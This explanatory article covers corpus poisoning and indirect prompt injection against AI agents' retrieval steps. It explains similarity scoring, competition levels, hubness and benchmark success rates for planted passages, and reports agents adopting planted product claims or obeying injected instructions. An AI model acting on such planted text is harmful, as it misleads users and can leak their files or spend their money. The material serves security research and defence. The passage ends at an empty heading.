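# How attackers get untrusted text selected by an AI agent's retrieval step

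## How an agent's retrieval step chooses what it reads

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, opening files or sending email. The web and most companies' files are too large for a model to read in full for every question, so agents have a retrieval step, a component that searches a collection of texts, called the corpus, and passes a few items to the model. The model then uses those items to answer or act. Engineers call this combination of search and text generation retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

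Other people, some of them malicious, write much of what an agent searches, but their text can affect the agent only if the retrieval step selects it. Planted text is text that an attacker puts where an agent may retrieve it, and corpus poisoning means adding such text to a corpus so that it comes up for chosen queries. Some planted text makes false claims, such as praise for a product that does not exist, and some contains instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of live websites, defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which a model follows instructions embedded in outside content. The attack works because many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data into one natural-language text, with no reliable boundary between them. Marketers use a related commercial practice, generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing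 and placing content so that AI search tools retrieve, cite or recommend it.

### From question to query

Suppose a cyclist tells an agent that the bike makes a horrible noise when it stops, and asks what to do. The agent writes its own search query, perhaps "fix squeaky bicycle brakes", rather than searching for the cyclist's words.

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes this rewriting. ChatGPT may estimate the user's location and turn a request for good restaurants nearby into "top restaurants San Francisco", and a stored note that the user is vegan may change the query further. One question can also lead to several searches. In the page's example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for the drug class, reads the results, and may then search for a specific compound and a conference. An attacker who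 plants text beforehand sees neither the user's words nor the resulting queries.

### Scoring five documents

The search system splits long documents into chunks in advance, so that one useful paragraph in a long manual can be retrieved by itself. OpenAI's file search tool for developers cuts files by default into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. A file of 4,000 tokens becomes nine chunks, which the system ranks separately.

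For each chunk, the system computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. OpenAI's tool uses 256 numbers per chunk. This example uses three, which represent how much a text concerns bicycles, brakes and noise, though the numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear labels. In this example, the cyclist's query has the embedding (1, 2, 2).

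The similarity score says how close two embeddings are. The usual choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one draws them as arrows:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1. For document A in the table below, it is (1×4 + 2×4 + 2×7) / (3 × 9) = 26/27, or 0.96.

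| Document | Embedding | Similarity score | Query words shared | Lexical rank | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oil on the rotor makes a bike squeal | (4, 4, 7) | 0.96 | 0 | 5 | 0.03178 |
| B. Fix loose bicycle brakes in ten minutes | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 | 3 | 1 | 0.03227 |
| C. Why car brakes squeal in the wet | (0, 3, 4) | 0.93 | 1 | 4 | 0.03175 |
| D. Fix a squeaky door hinge | (0, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 0.03175 |
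| E. Bicycle shop opening hours | (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.03126 |

The system passes only the k highest-scoring items, called the top-k, to the model. With k = 2, embedding search selects A, the best answer, and C, a page about cars. Document B scores 0.89 and is left out. Whether a document is selected therefore depends on the other documents' scores as much as on its own. A planted sixth document would have to beat 0.93, the score of the second-best genuine item, which is known as the competition level.

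Lexical search scores texts by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives extra weight to rare words and to matches in short documents, so E outranks C in the table although each shares one word with the query. Lexical search alone would select B and the door hinge. It puts A last because the query is about a squeaky bicycle and A describes the same problem in different words, as a bike that squeals.

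Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the two rankings. OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes a merging rule called reciprocal rank fusion, with adjustable weights for the two rankings. A common version with equal weights scores each document by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list. Document A ranks first by embedding and fifth by words, so it scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.03178. The top two are now B and A, the only pages useful to the cyclist. A makes the top two only narrowly, because the rule counts positions and ignores the distances between scores.

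Many systems then add a reranker, a second, slower model that reads the query and each candidate text together and reorders the results of the first search. Here it would probably put A above B. Rerankers are too slow to run on a whole corpus, so they can't recover a document that the first search missed.

OpenAI's file search tool follows this whole sequence. It rewrites the query, splits complex questions into parallel searches, runs keyword and embedding searches, and reranks the results. By default, it passes at most 20 chunks to the model, or 16,000 tokens at the default chunk size, regardless of how many files the store holds.

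Web agents add further rounds of selection. In the benchmark from *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a search returns only titles, addresses and dates, and the agent then chooses which pages to open. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies three open-source agents that write long reports from many searches. These agents often work from the search engine's snippet of about 25 words, because sites such as Reddit block simple requests for the full page. When full pages are available, Co-STORM keeps 1,000 words per turn of its internal discussion and STORM keeps 4,000 words of merged content. OmniThink cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three most similar to each section of its report. The five-document example also simplifies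 how web results are ranked. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks them by multiple factors meant to find relevant and reliable information.

### Who can write into the corpus

An attacker can plant text without breaking into a system. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attacker who only needs to be able to place content in a web page, an email, a document, a database record or the response of an online service. How hard this is depends on the corpus.

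Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but a search engine may not show it. Zhang and colleagues cite the search-optimization industry, worth more than $80 billion a year, as a sign of how hard it is to get a page returned. User-generated content removes much of that difficulty because ordinary visitors can add text to pages that already appear in search results, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. Moderators may delete what they add.

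Anyone who has a mailbox's address can send text to it, but company document stores are usually harder to reach. Zhang and colleagues object that studies of RAG poisoning tend to assume attackers can write to the store, which they say is often unrealistic for proprietary or curated stores. Their objection is fair for a folder of approved manuals, but weaker for a store that also takes in support tickets, invoices and job applications, all of which outsiders write.

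Consumer agents now read several of these corpora at once. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan. Both Dots and Meta's rival product can access emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). One use OpenAI advertises, in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, is watching several websites for apartments that fit a budget. Strangers write the listings and some of the user's email, and the agent that reads both may be able to spend the user's money.

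### What the attacker knows about the retrieval model

Studies make different assumptions about the attacker's write access and about how much the attacker can learn about the model that scores the text. A result under one assumption does not carry over to another.

An attacker with full access, often called white-box access, has the embedding model's parameters and can calculate how a change of wording would affect the similarity score. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, consider such access unrealistic for modern deployments, which often rely on closed commercial models. But it is realistic enough when a developer uses an embedding model that anyone can download.

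An attacker with query-only access can send text to the embedding model and get the embedding back, as any paying customer can, but cannot inspect the model's internals. Chang and colleagues assume an attacker who has this access and can add a single item to a corpus, but cannot see its other contents.

An attacker with no access cannot query the embedding model. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the agent's embedding model or reranker and can only use the same public search engine as the agent and see which pages it returns.

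Studies also make an easily overlooked assumption about how much the attacker knows of the user's query. Chang and colleagues' attacker targets a particular query, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker knows the topic but not the wording. An attack that succeeds against one known query may fail on a paraphrase of it, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker had to guess.

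### Retrieved, used, acted on

Suppose someone plants a text in the cyclist's corpus that praises an invented brake spray. Three events can follow, and studies often blur them.

Exposure occurs when the retrieval step selects the planted text and returns it to the agent. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which this happens. Answer accuracy alone cannot distinguish whether planted text was retrieved from whether it affected the answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures only the retrieved candidates and warns that its summary score is not the probability of a wrong answer. Ordinary measures of search quality cannot replace the exposure rate either. In one of the study's comparisons, on the NFCorpus collection, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.230 to 0.160 as the poisoning level rose from 1 to 5, while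 exposure rose only from 0.889 to 0.910. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that search their own stored conversations, also measures the planted share of the retrieved text and how often a planted item ranked first.

The second event is use. Zhang and colleagues count the reports that cite a page containing planted text. Bi and colleagues count adoption, which occurs when the agent treats an invented brand as a candidate, or accepts a claim in the brand's favour, in a message before its final answer. Dividing either count by the number of exposed runs gives a rate of use given exposure.

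The third is a changed answer or action. For Zhang and colleagues this means that the report names the invented product. Bi and colleagues require the final answer to present the invented brand positively, and a remark as weak as "worth considering" is enough. They report the result as a fooled rate:

fooled rate = (runs with exposure and endorsement) / (runs with exposure)

For an indirect prompt injection, the equivalent measure is the share of exposed runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, such as forwarding a file.

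The citation rate of poisoned pages is a poor measure of how often they cause harm. A report can cite a poisoned page without naming the product, or be influenced by planted text it never cites. An agent can also adopt a false claim and then drop it after checking other pages, which Bi and colleagues record separately as recovery.

Exposure is different, because planted text that never reaches the agent cannot change what it does. Write E for exposure and H for the harmful answer or action. Then

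Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H given E)

When Zhang and colleagues planted text on a single page, Co-STORM, one of the systems they studied, was exposed to it in 60.6% of runs. About 51% of the reports from those runs named the invented product, so 30.7% of all reports named it.

The formula holds because reports in those experiments named the product only when the agent had read the planted text, which is easy to guarantee with an invented product. If the planted text praised a real brake spray, some reports would recommend the spray anyway, and a researcher would have to subtract the rate at which reports recommend it when the corpus contains no planted text.

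An agent that is less likely to fall for planted text can still do more harm if it retrieves such text more often. An agent that retrieves planted text in 2% of runs and falls for it half the time does harm in 1% of runs. One that retrieves it in 60% of runs and falls for it a tenth of the time does harm in 6%.

Studies' results also depend on where they draw the line between an agent being exposed to planted text and being fooled by it. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as exposed when its search returns the altered page. OmniThink then compares pieces of that page with the section it is writing and discards most of them, so planted text can count as exposed even if the report-writing model never reads it. Some of the model's apparent resistance comes from this second retrieval step, so an exposure rate from one study and a fooled rate from another can be multiplied to estimate risk only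 if both concern the same text in the same kind of system.

### Tests that start after retrieval

Research on indirect prompt injection began mostly with the second factor, what an agent does once it reads hostile text. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) traces the main benchmarks. InjecAgent paired ordinary user tasks with hostile content and checked for harmful actions and theft of private data. AgentDojo had agents carry out realistic tasks over untrusted data so that researchers could compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. Agent Security Bench widened the range of tools and attacks. WASP placed injections in realistic web sessions and scored partial progress toward the attacker's goal separately from reaching it.

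Chang and colleagues argue that most evaluations assumed the agent would retrieve the hostile text. They list three typical set-ups. In the first, the hostile text is in the latest email and the user asks the agent to respond to that email. In the second, the researchers build a corpus around a single malicious text. In the third, the attack works only if the user's query happens to contain special trigger words. When Chang and colleagues instead put ordinary injected instructions, not written to rank well, into 11 standard search collections, natural queries never retrieved them. Text built for retrieval did far better in the same study, so the finding doesn't prove that agents are safe. The chance of retrieval can be zero or much higher, depending on how the text is written.

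Current tests still often begin after the agent has reached the injected text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent sessions and replayed each on the new model from the place where the injection appears. Gray Swan required that outsiders could reasonably write to that place, but the test does not measure whether the new model would have gone there. According to the report, comparisons between models on this test need caution because replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, and because the program that writes the injections had trained against Anthropic's Claude models. The success rate is at best an upper bound on how often users come to harm in the cases tested. How far the true rate falls below that bound depends on how often agents encounter the injected text, which the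 replay does not measure.

The important question is whether attackers can raise the odds that an agent reads the content they plant, and by how much. They don't need to control what it reads, just as spammers don't need to control who opens an email. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another recent benchmark, applies the overly strict standard of control. Its ethics statement treats it as reassuring that an attacker who plants content cannot control whether or when an agent reads it.

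A small risk per run also adds up over many runs. If the exposure rate is 1% and the agent obeys half of the planted instructions it reads, the chance of harm is 0.5% per run. Over 200 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real runs are not independent, since an agent that checks the same apartment sites every morning will retrieve the same planted listing every morning or not at all.

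## Theory: when planted text can outrank genuine text

The retrieval step selects a planted text only if the text outscores all but a few genuine ones. For a query q and a planted text p, the condition is

sim(q, p) > c_k(q)

Here sim is the similarity score and c_k(q) is the competition level, the score of the k-th best genuine item for query q. If an attacker plants several texts, the best-scoring one must meet the same condition, and each additional one must beat a higher-ranked genuine item to be selected. With k = 5, the second-best planted text has to beat the fourth-best genuine item.

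Defenders can also use the condition to screen new documents. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, computed the competition level for each of 5,571 sample queries. Before admitting a document, a system can then count how many of those levels the document would exceed.

### Well-covered and thinly covered questions

Suppose an agent searches ten million web pages and passes five to the model. One cyclist asks how to fix squeaky brakes, which hundreds of pages explain. Another asks how to tighten the hinge of a folding bike discontinued in 1987, which only one page explains. The table gives invented similarity scores for the five best genuine pages for each question.

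| Rank | Squeaky brakes | Old hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 (competition level) | 0.84 | 0.58 |

A planted text that scores 0.75 for both questions misses the top five for the question about the brakes but ranks second for the one about the hinge. The excellent page about the hinge doesn't prevent this, because the planted text only has to place fifth or higher to be selected.

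Adding a million recipes to the corpus changes neither column, since no recipe scores above 0.58 for either question. Adding four decent pages about the hinge, with scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79, raises the competition level from 0.58 to 0.79 and keeps the planted text from being selected. A bike shop's folder of 300 pages can therefore be harder to poison for a given question than the whole web. One long manual may provide enough competition, because the system ranks its chunks separately.

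Corpus size still matters indirectly, since a larger collection usually holds more good answers. But Chang and colleagues saw no link between size and attack success across their 11 collections, which ran from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Planted text can also be selected with a lower score when the agent reads more results (a larger k), because the twentieth-best genuine page scores no higher than the fifth-best.

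Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, express competition as density. Their model explains how pages on a popular topic, such as crime films, can push pages on a niche neighbour, such as film noir, out of the top-k, and it does not address attacks. It treats documents as points scattered at random around the query. If m documents on average lie closer to the query than a given text does, the chance that none does is e^(−m). The chance that fewer than five do, which puts the text in the top five, is 95% when m is 2 and 3% when m is 10. These percentages are only illustrative because real documents cluster more than random points, but density far from the query has no effect in either case. A page about crime films that scores well for a film noir query blocks both planted text and the genuine film noir page, even if it answers the query poorly.

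The best genuine answer in a corpus can still not resemble the question very closely, which often leaves planted text a lot of room to score higher. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024) measured the angle between the embeddings of queries and of the textbook passages that Contriever, a much-studied embedding model, retrieved for them. The angle averaged about 70 degrees, a cosine similarity of only 0.34.

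### Why one text can serve many queries

An attacker who doesn't know the user's exact words cares about the share of likely queries for which the planted text meets the condition. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) defines success as the probability that a query drawn from some range returns at least one planted text.

Queries on one topic lie close together in the embedding space, so a point in the middle of them is close to them all. If a large set of queries has embeddings of length 1 and the average similarity between pairs is s, the direction of their average embedding has an average similarity of √s to the queries. If s is 0.64, as it might be for differently worded questions about brake noise, this direction scores 0.8 for a typical query and would usually exceed a competition level of 0.7. If s is 0.04, as it might be for questions on unrelated subjects, it scores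 0.2 and would almost never exceed that level.

Covering a wide range of queries therefore takes several texts. Ben-Tov and Sharif show that choosing the best few is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is always fast, because it contains the set-cover problem of covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets. There may also be no sentence whose embedding points exactly in the middle direction. In their tests on single topics, though, real text achieved most of what an exact match would have.

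Some points in a data set are close to many others without anyone intending it. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, and in a space with few dimensions most counts stay near it. When there are many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others, while some points are not among the nearest neighbours of any. In a simulation with 10,000 random points, the skewness of the counts (0 for a symmetrical distribution) rose from 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 5.4 in 100.

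Hubs arise because a point near the centre of the data is closer, on average, to everything else. Radovanović and colleagues proved for normally distributed data that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough. Real data forms clusters, and hubs sat near the centres of clusters in most of the 50 data sets they examined, which included text collections. In their simulations, marked hubs failed to appear only when cosine similarity was used on points spread evenly around the origin, where no direction is more central than another.

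In search, a hub is a document that turns up for unrelated queries. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a test that ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages and counted the top ten results for each query. That made 69,800 places in the results, so at least 30% of the passages could not appear in any of them. With one version of an experimental model, 97% of the passages never appeared, and about 2,500 filled all the places.

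A deliberate hub can be the top result for far more queries than a natural one. In a collection of 5,000 images, the most common natural hub was the top result for 102 of 25,000 text queries, while a single image slightly altered by Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* was the top result for more than 21,000. That figure doesn't apply to documents, because an image can change by tiny amounts in thousands of pixels, whereas text changes by at least a character at a time. Security researchers now treat hubs in text collections as a threat as well, and *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for them. Natural hubs complicate the search, because Pathak and Sharma could not tell them from planted ones by their retrieval counts.

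The shape of the embedding space affects how many queries one planted text can match. Some models crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts get high similarity scores, a property called anisotropy. Among models that use cosine similarity, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks tended to do better against the more anisotropic ones, though this is a correlation over a handful of models. High scores alone can't explain the correlation, because a narrow cone also raises the scores of genuine texts, and with them the competition level. They suggest instead that when queries are spread over a wider region, an attacker needs more planted texts to cover them.

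Anisotropy also makes queries on different topics point in similar directions. Pathak and Sharma compared the average direction of each topic's queries with the average direction of all queries and found mean similarities between 0.47 and 0.96 in five models. A point that scores well on one topic therefore tends to appear for others. When they penalised a point for appearing outside its topic, the share of all queries for which it appeared fell from 21% to 1%, but the share within its target topic also fell, from 93% to 25%. Isolated subjects are an exception. A point could do well on a small set of Covid queries while almost never appearing for other queries.

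Some models score texts by the dot product alone, without dividing by embedding length as cosine similarity does. A very long embedding then raises a text's score on every query that points in roughly the same direction. For a query embedding of length 1, a text with cosine 0.3 and embedding length 30 scores 9, while a closer text with cosine 0.9 and embedding length 3 scores 2.7. Ben-Tov and Sharif found dot-product models more vulnerable than cosine models, and the planted texts that succeeded against them had unusually long embeddings.

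### Lexical search and retrievers with several vectors

Lexical search has no comparable middle point, because every word is a separate dimension. In BM25, repeating a word brings diminishing returns and extra length lowers the score, so one text can't easily match many differently worded queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to build passages that BM25 would return for broad groups of questions. The resulting passages repeated one word, such as "what", and none of the 50 they planted reached the top 20 for any test question. This protection is weaker when the attacker knows the query, because lexical search ranks a text higher when it contains the query's words.

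The competition level depends on the search method as well as the corpus, since a genuine answer keeps planted text out only if the method ranks it highly. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings with too few numbers cannot produce every possible top-k. For n documents and embeddings of d numbers, producing every combination requires

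d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, and 2γ is the smallest allowed gap between the scores of chosen and rejected documents. With a million documents, k = 100 and a gap of 0.2, d must be at least 425, and their experiments suggest that the real requirement is several times higher. In a test collection of simple statements about what people like, leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100, while BM25 found nearly all. BM25 has the opposite weakness. On a smaller version with synonyms in place of the original words, its score fell by 89%, against 39% for one of the embedding models. Weller and colleagues did not study attacks, but each genuine answer that a search method misses leaves a place for something else.

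ColBERT, a multi-vector retriever, keeps a separate vector for each token. It finds the best match in the text for each query token and adds up these matches:

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

When a retriever represents each text with several vectors, a planted text needs a good match for each part of the query, not just a good match on average. Zhong and colleagues found ColBERT far less vulnerable than Contriever, but only about as hard to attack as DPR, the most resistant single-vector model in their study. Comparing ColBERT with Contriever alone would therefore overstate how much protection several vectors provide.

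Under hybrid search, a planted text has to score well on both embedding and lexical matching. Suppose it ranks first by embedding but shares no words with the query, so it is missing from the lexical list. Under the rank-fusion rule from the bicycle example, it scores 1/61, or about 0.0164. Any genuine document that ranks 61st or better in both lists scores higher.

### How hard it is to find a winning text

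Even if a text that beats the competition level exists, it may be hard to find. Chang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, but that under a simplifying assumption an attacker can efficiently find a text that is nearly the best possible.

The hardness proof considers an attacker who can add a limited number of words to a fixed message and must decide whether any choice of words raises the similarity score above a given threshold. It uses a deliberately simple embedding, in which each added word contributes a fixed number to the first coordinate. For example, suppose the message contributes (0, 10) and the query is (10, 10). The score reaches 1 only if the added words' numbers sum to exactly 10. If the available words have the numbers 4, 6 and 9, the attacker can reach 10 by adding the first two. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 9, the nearest totals are 9 and 11, which give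 scores of 0.9986 and 0.9989. A method that could always tell whether a score above 0.9995 is possible would therefore solve subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target.

Chang and colleagues introduce the result by pointing out that the attacker can't see the corpus and so doesn't know the competition level. In the proof, however, the attacker knows this threshold. The difficulty comes from the number of word combinations, so seeing the corpus would not remove it.

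The result also does not protect real systems. Subset-sum is easy for small targets because a computer can list every total the numbers can make. It becomes hard only when the target has many digits. For a 30-digit target, the threshold in the proof differs from 1 only at about the sixtieth decimal place. The competition levels that Chang and colleagues measured were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, well below that threshold.

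The near-optimality theorem assumes that the score is a sum of separate contributions, one for the word in each position:

score = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂) + … + fₙ(wₙ)

Under this assumption, an attacker with query-only access can find, with probability as close to 1 as desired, a wording that scores within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. The number of calls to the embedding model grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. By comparison, trying every combination of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 3 × 10²³ calls.

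The assumption means that a word's contribution to the score doesn't depend on the other words, so the search over combinations splits into separate small choices. The theorem doesn't contradict the hardness proof because the assumption fails in that proof's setting. The embedding there is a sum over words, but the score is not, because cosine similarity divides by the embedding's length, which depends on all the words together.

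The assumption fails when words interact. "Spring" brings a text closer to questions about bicycle suspension when it is next to "fork", and closer to questions about gardening when next to "tulips". Modern embedding models compute each word's representation from the words around it, so a sum is at best an approximation. Chang and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that many models pool the words at the end, which makes their order less important, but words can still affect each other in a model that ignores order. When the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, though an attack may still work.

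Even where the theorem applies, a text that scores close to the best possible may still score too low to be selected. If the best possible wording scores 0.80 and ε is 0.02, the attacker will beat a competition level of 0.75, but no wording will beat 0.85.

### What theory cannot settle about live systems

An outsider can't calculate a live search engine's competition level from theory, because the ranking formula is unknown. If the formula includes site reputation, a text with a near-perfect similarity score could rank below a mediocre page on a well-known site. The near-optimality theorem also requires access to the embedding model used for ranking, which a public search box doesn't provide.

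Large systems don't apply the selection condition exactly either, because they save time by using approximate indexes, which skip most comparisons. The index that Pathak and Sharma tested found 93% to 96% of the true ten nearest items. A planted text that beats the competition level can therefore be missed, and one just below it can be retrieved because the index overlooked a genuine item. If the system uses a reranker, the text must also score well with a different model.

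The competition level changes whenever someone publishes a good answer or an agent words its query differently. If an agent runs ten searches for one question, each search has its own competition level, and a planted text has to beat only one of them to reach the model.

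## Benchmark experiments on embedding search

Researchers measure how often a retrieval step selects planted text by adding the text to public search collections. Each collection has a corpus, a set of questions and a list of the documents that answer each question. Most of the experiments below use collections from BEIR, a suite for comparing retrieval models. Two of the largest are Natural Questions, with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and 3,452 test questions, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web passages and 6,980 test questions.

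Researchers choose an embedding model, build a few planted passages for it, add them to the corpus and run the test questions. The success rate is the share of questions for which at least one planted passage ranks in the top k results, so it is an exposure rate. Studies usually set k at 5, 10 or 20, but they differ more in what the attacker knows. Some give the attacker a sample of questions and test on different ones. Others build one passage for one question that the attacker knows word for word, which makes the attack much easier.

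### Few passages, many unseen questions

Zhong and colleagues established this design in 2023. Their attacker had white-box access to the embedding model and could use the training questions of Natural Questions but not its test questions. The passages therefore had to be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen, on subjects from basketball to plant biology.

A single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84% of the test questions on Contriever, which learned from unlabelled text. The other four models were supervised, meaning they had also trained on questions paired with the right passages. On these models, one passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of questions. Adding passages raised the rate. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, it was at least 50% on all five models.

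Two years later, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reran the original code. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate on Natural Questions, first in the original study and then in the repeat. Contriever-ms is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and the two DPR models differ in their training data.

| Embedding model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
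|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

Most of the results held up when repeated, but one passage worked for 48% of questions on Contriever-ms, not the 0.5% originally reported. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original table, but that can't be the whole explanation, because success rates were also much higher in the repeat with 10 and 50 passages, and on MS MARCO, where 50 passages reached 95% rather than 35%. The claim that one passage almost never works on supervised models is therefore true of DPR and ANCE but not of Contriever-ms.

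Zhong and colleagues also added 50 passages, built from Natural Questions for the retrieval model Contriever, to other collections. The passages reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about finance, 90% of questions about Covid research and 98% of claims in a fact-checking collection. The rate was lowest, at 70%, on ArguAna, where each query is an argument and the task is to find the best counterargument.

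Overlap between the question sets explains only part of this. Zhong and colleagues also looked up the training question most similar to each test question and planted only the passage that worked best for that training question. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, the success rate fell from 76% to 25%. Most of the earlier successes had come from passages built for other subjects, as one would expect if the passages were acting as hubs.

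Contriever is vulnerable to such hubs largely because it scores texts by the dot product, which favors long embeddings. In one test by Li and colleagues, planted passages had an average embedding length of 8.5 on Contriever, compared with 1.7 for genuine passages. On Dragon+, a newer model that resisted the attack better, the averages were 71 for planted passages and 66 for genuine ones. When Zhong and colleagues gave every passage embedding the same length, which amounts to cosine scoring, the attack's success rate on Contriever fell from 99.4% to zero. Contriever might still be vulnerable to passages built for cosine scoring, since Zhong and colleagues had built theirs for dot-product scoring.

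Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models and found Contriever unusually easy to attack. Many early studies relied on Contriever, but this finding makes it a poor stand-in for embedding models in general.

BM25 returned none of the passages built to attack Contriever and none of those built to attack BM25 itself. ColBERT returned at least one of 50 planted passages for 11.5% of questions, or 20.1% when the passages were longer. Zhong and colleagues suggest that changing a single token has less effect on a model that compares many vectors.

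### Passages that carry a message

Most of the 2023 passages were strings of unrelated words. They could push genuine results down, but an attacker usually wants the agent to read a claim or an instruction. When Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed false claim, the success rate on Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten.

Ben-Tov and Sharif required every passage to contain a fixed message and to be actual text, since a real attacker can only plant text. The 2023 method works on tokens, and its token lists often change when converted to text and back. Ben-Tov and Sharif found this to be the main reason the method reached the top 10 for as few as 27% of known questions on one of their models, although it reached the top 10 for 100% on others.

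The paper's own attack, which also assumes white-box access, did much better, but its success depended on how much the attacker knew about the questions. All the tests used MS MARCO.

- For a single known question, one passage took first place every time on all nine models. The message alone never reached the top 10.
- For a topic, such as Harry Potter, the attacker saw half of the questions and the researchers tested on the other half. Ten passages among 8.8 million reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen questions, averaged over eight topics, on six of the nine models.
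- For questions on any subject, one passage achieved nothing. A hundred passages reached the top 10 for 5% to 20% of questions on most models.

The last result is far below the 99% that Zhong and colleagues reported for 50 passages on Contriever and MS MARCO. The rates are not directly comparable, because Zhong and colleagues counted the top 20 results and used passages that carried no message. But the lower range is probably a better guide to what an attacker with a message could achieve across all subjects, at least on models other than Contriever.

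### Success rates that depend on the count

Some later studies report higher rates partly because they made success easier. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared a new white-box attack with the 2023 method. With the ANCE model and the Natural Questions dataset, one passage from the new attack reached the top 20 for 81% of questions, and one passage from the 2023 method did so for 66%. The original study and the repeat had both found 1% for the 2023 method on that model.

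The most likely reason is that Su and colleagues ranked each planted passage against 10,000 randomly chosen passages instead of all 2.7 million. The 20th-best passage in such a sample would rank around 5,400th in the full corpus, so the planted passage faced much weaker competition. Even a version of the attack that chose its word changes at random succeeded for 31% of questions. The comparison between the two methods is still useful, but neither rate measures how often the passage would appear in a search of the whole corpus.

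This does not conflict with the finding that corpus size has little effect, because a random sample removes good answers along with everything else.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who doesn't know the questions. The attacker starts from a document that ranks first for some question and tries to produce a meaningless text with nearly the same embedding. By the paper's main measure, an attack succeeds when the planted text outranks the lowest-scoring relevant document.

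That standard is easy to meet when many documents are relevant. In one question set with an average of 95 relevant documents per question, the attack succeeded 98% of the time by this measure but reached the top 10 for only 43% of questions. Across six question sets, the top-10 rate ranged from 32% to 50%, usually below the 2023 method's rate in the same tests. But the new text was much closer to ordinary writing by a language model's measure, which could help it pass filters that look for unnatural text.

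Li and colleagues also tried the older attack using only a sample of the corpus and no questions. On Contriever and Contriever-ms, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus was enough to reach the top 20 results for more than 80% of questions in two small collections. In ArguAna, that is about one passage. The attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

### One planted item for one known question

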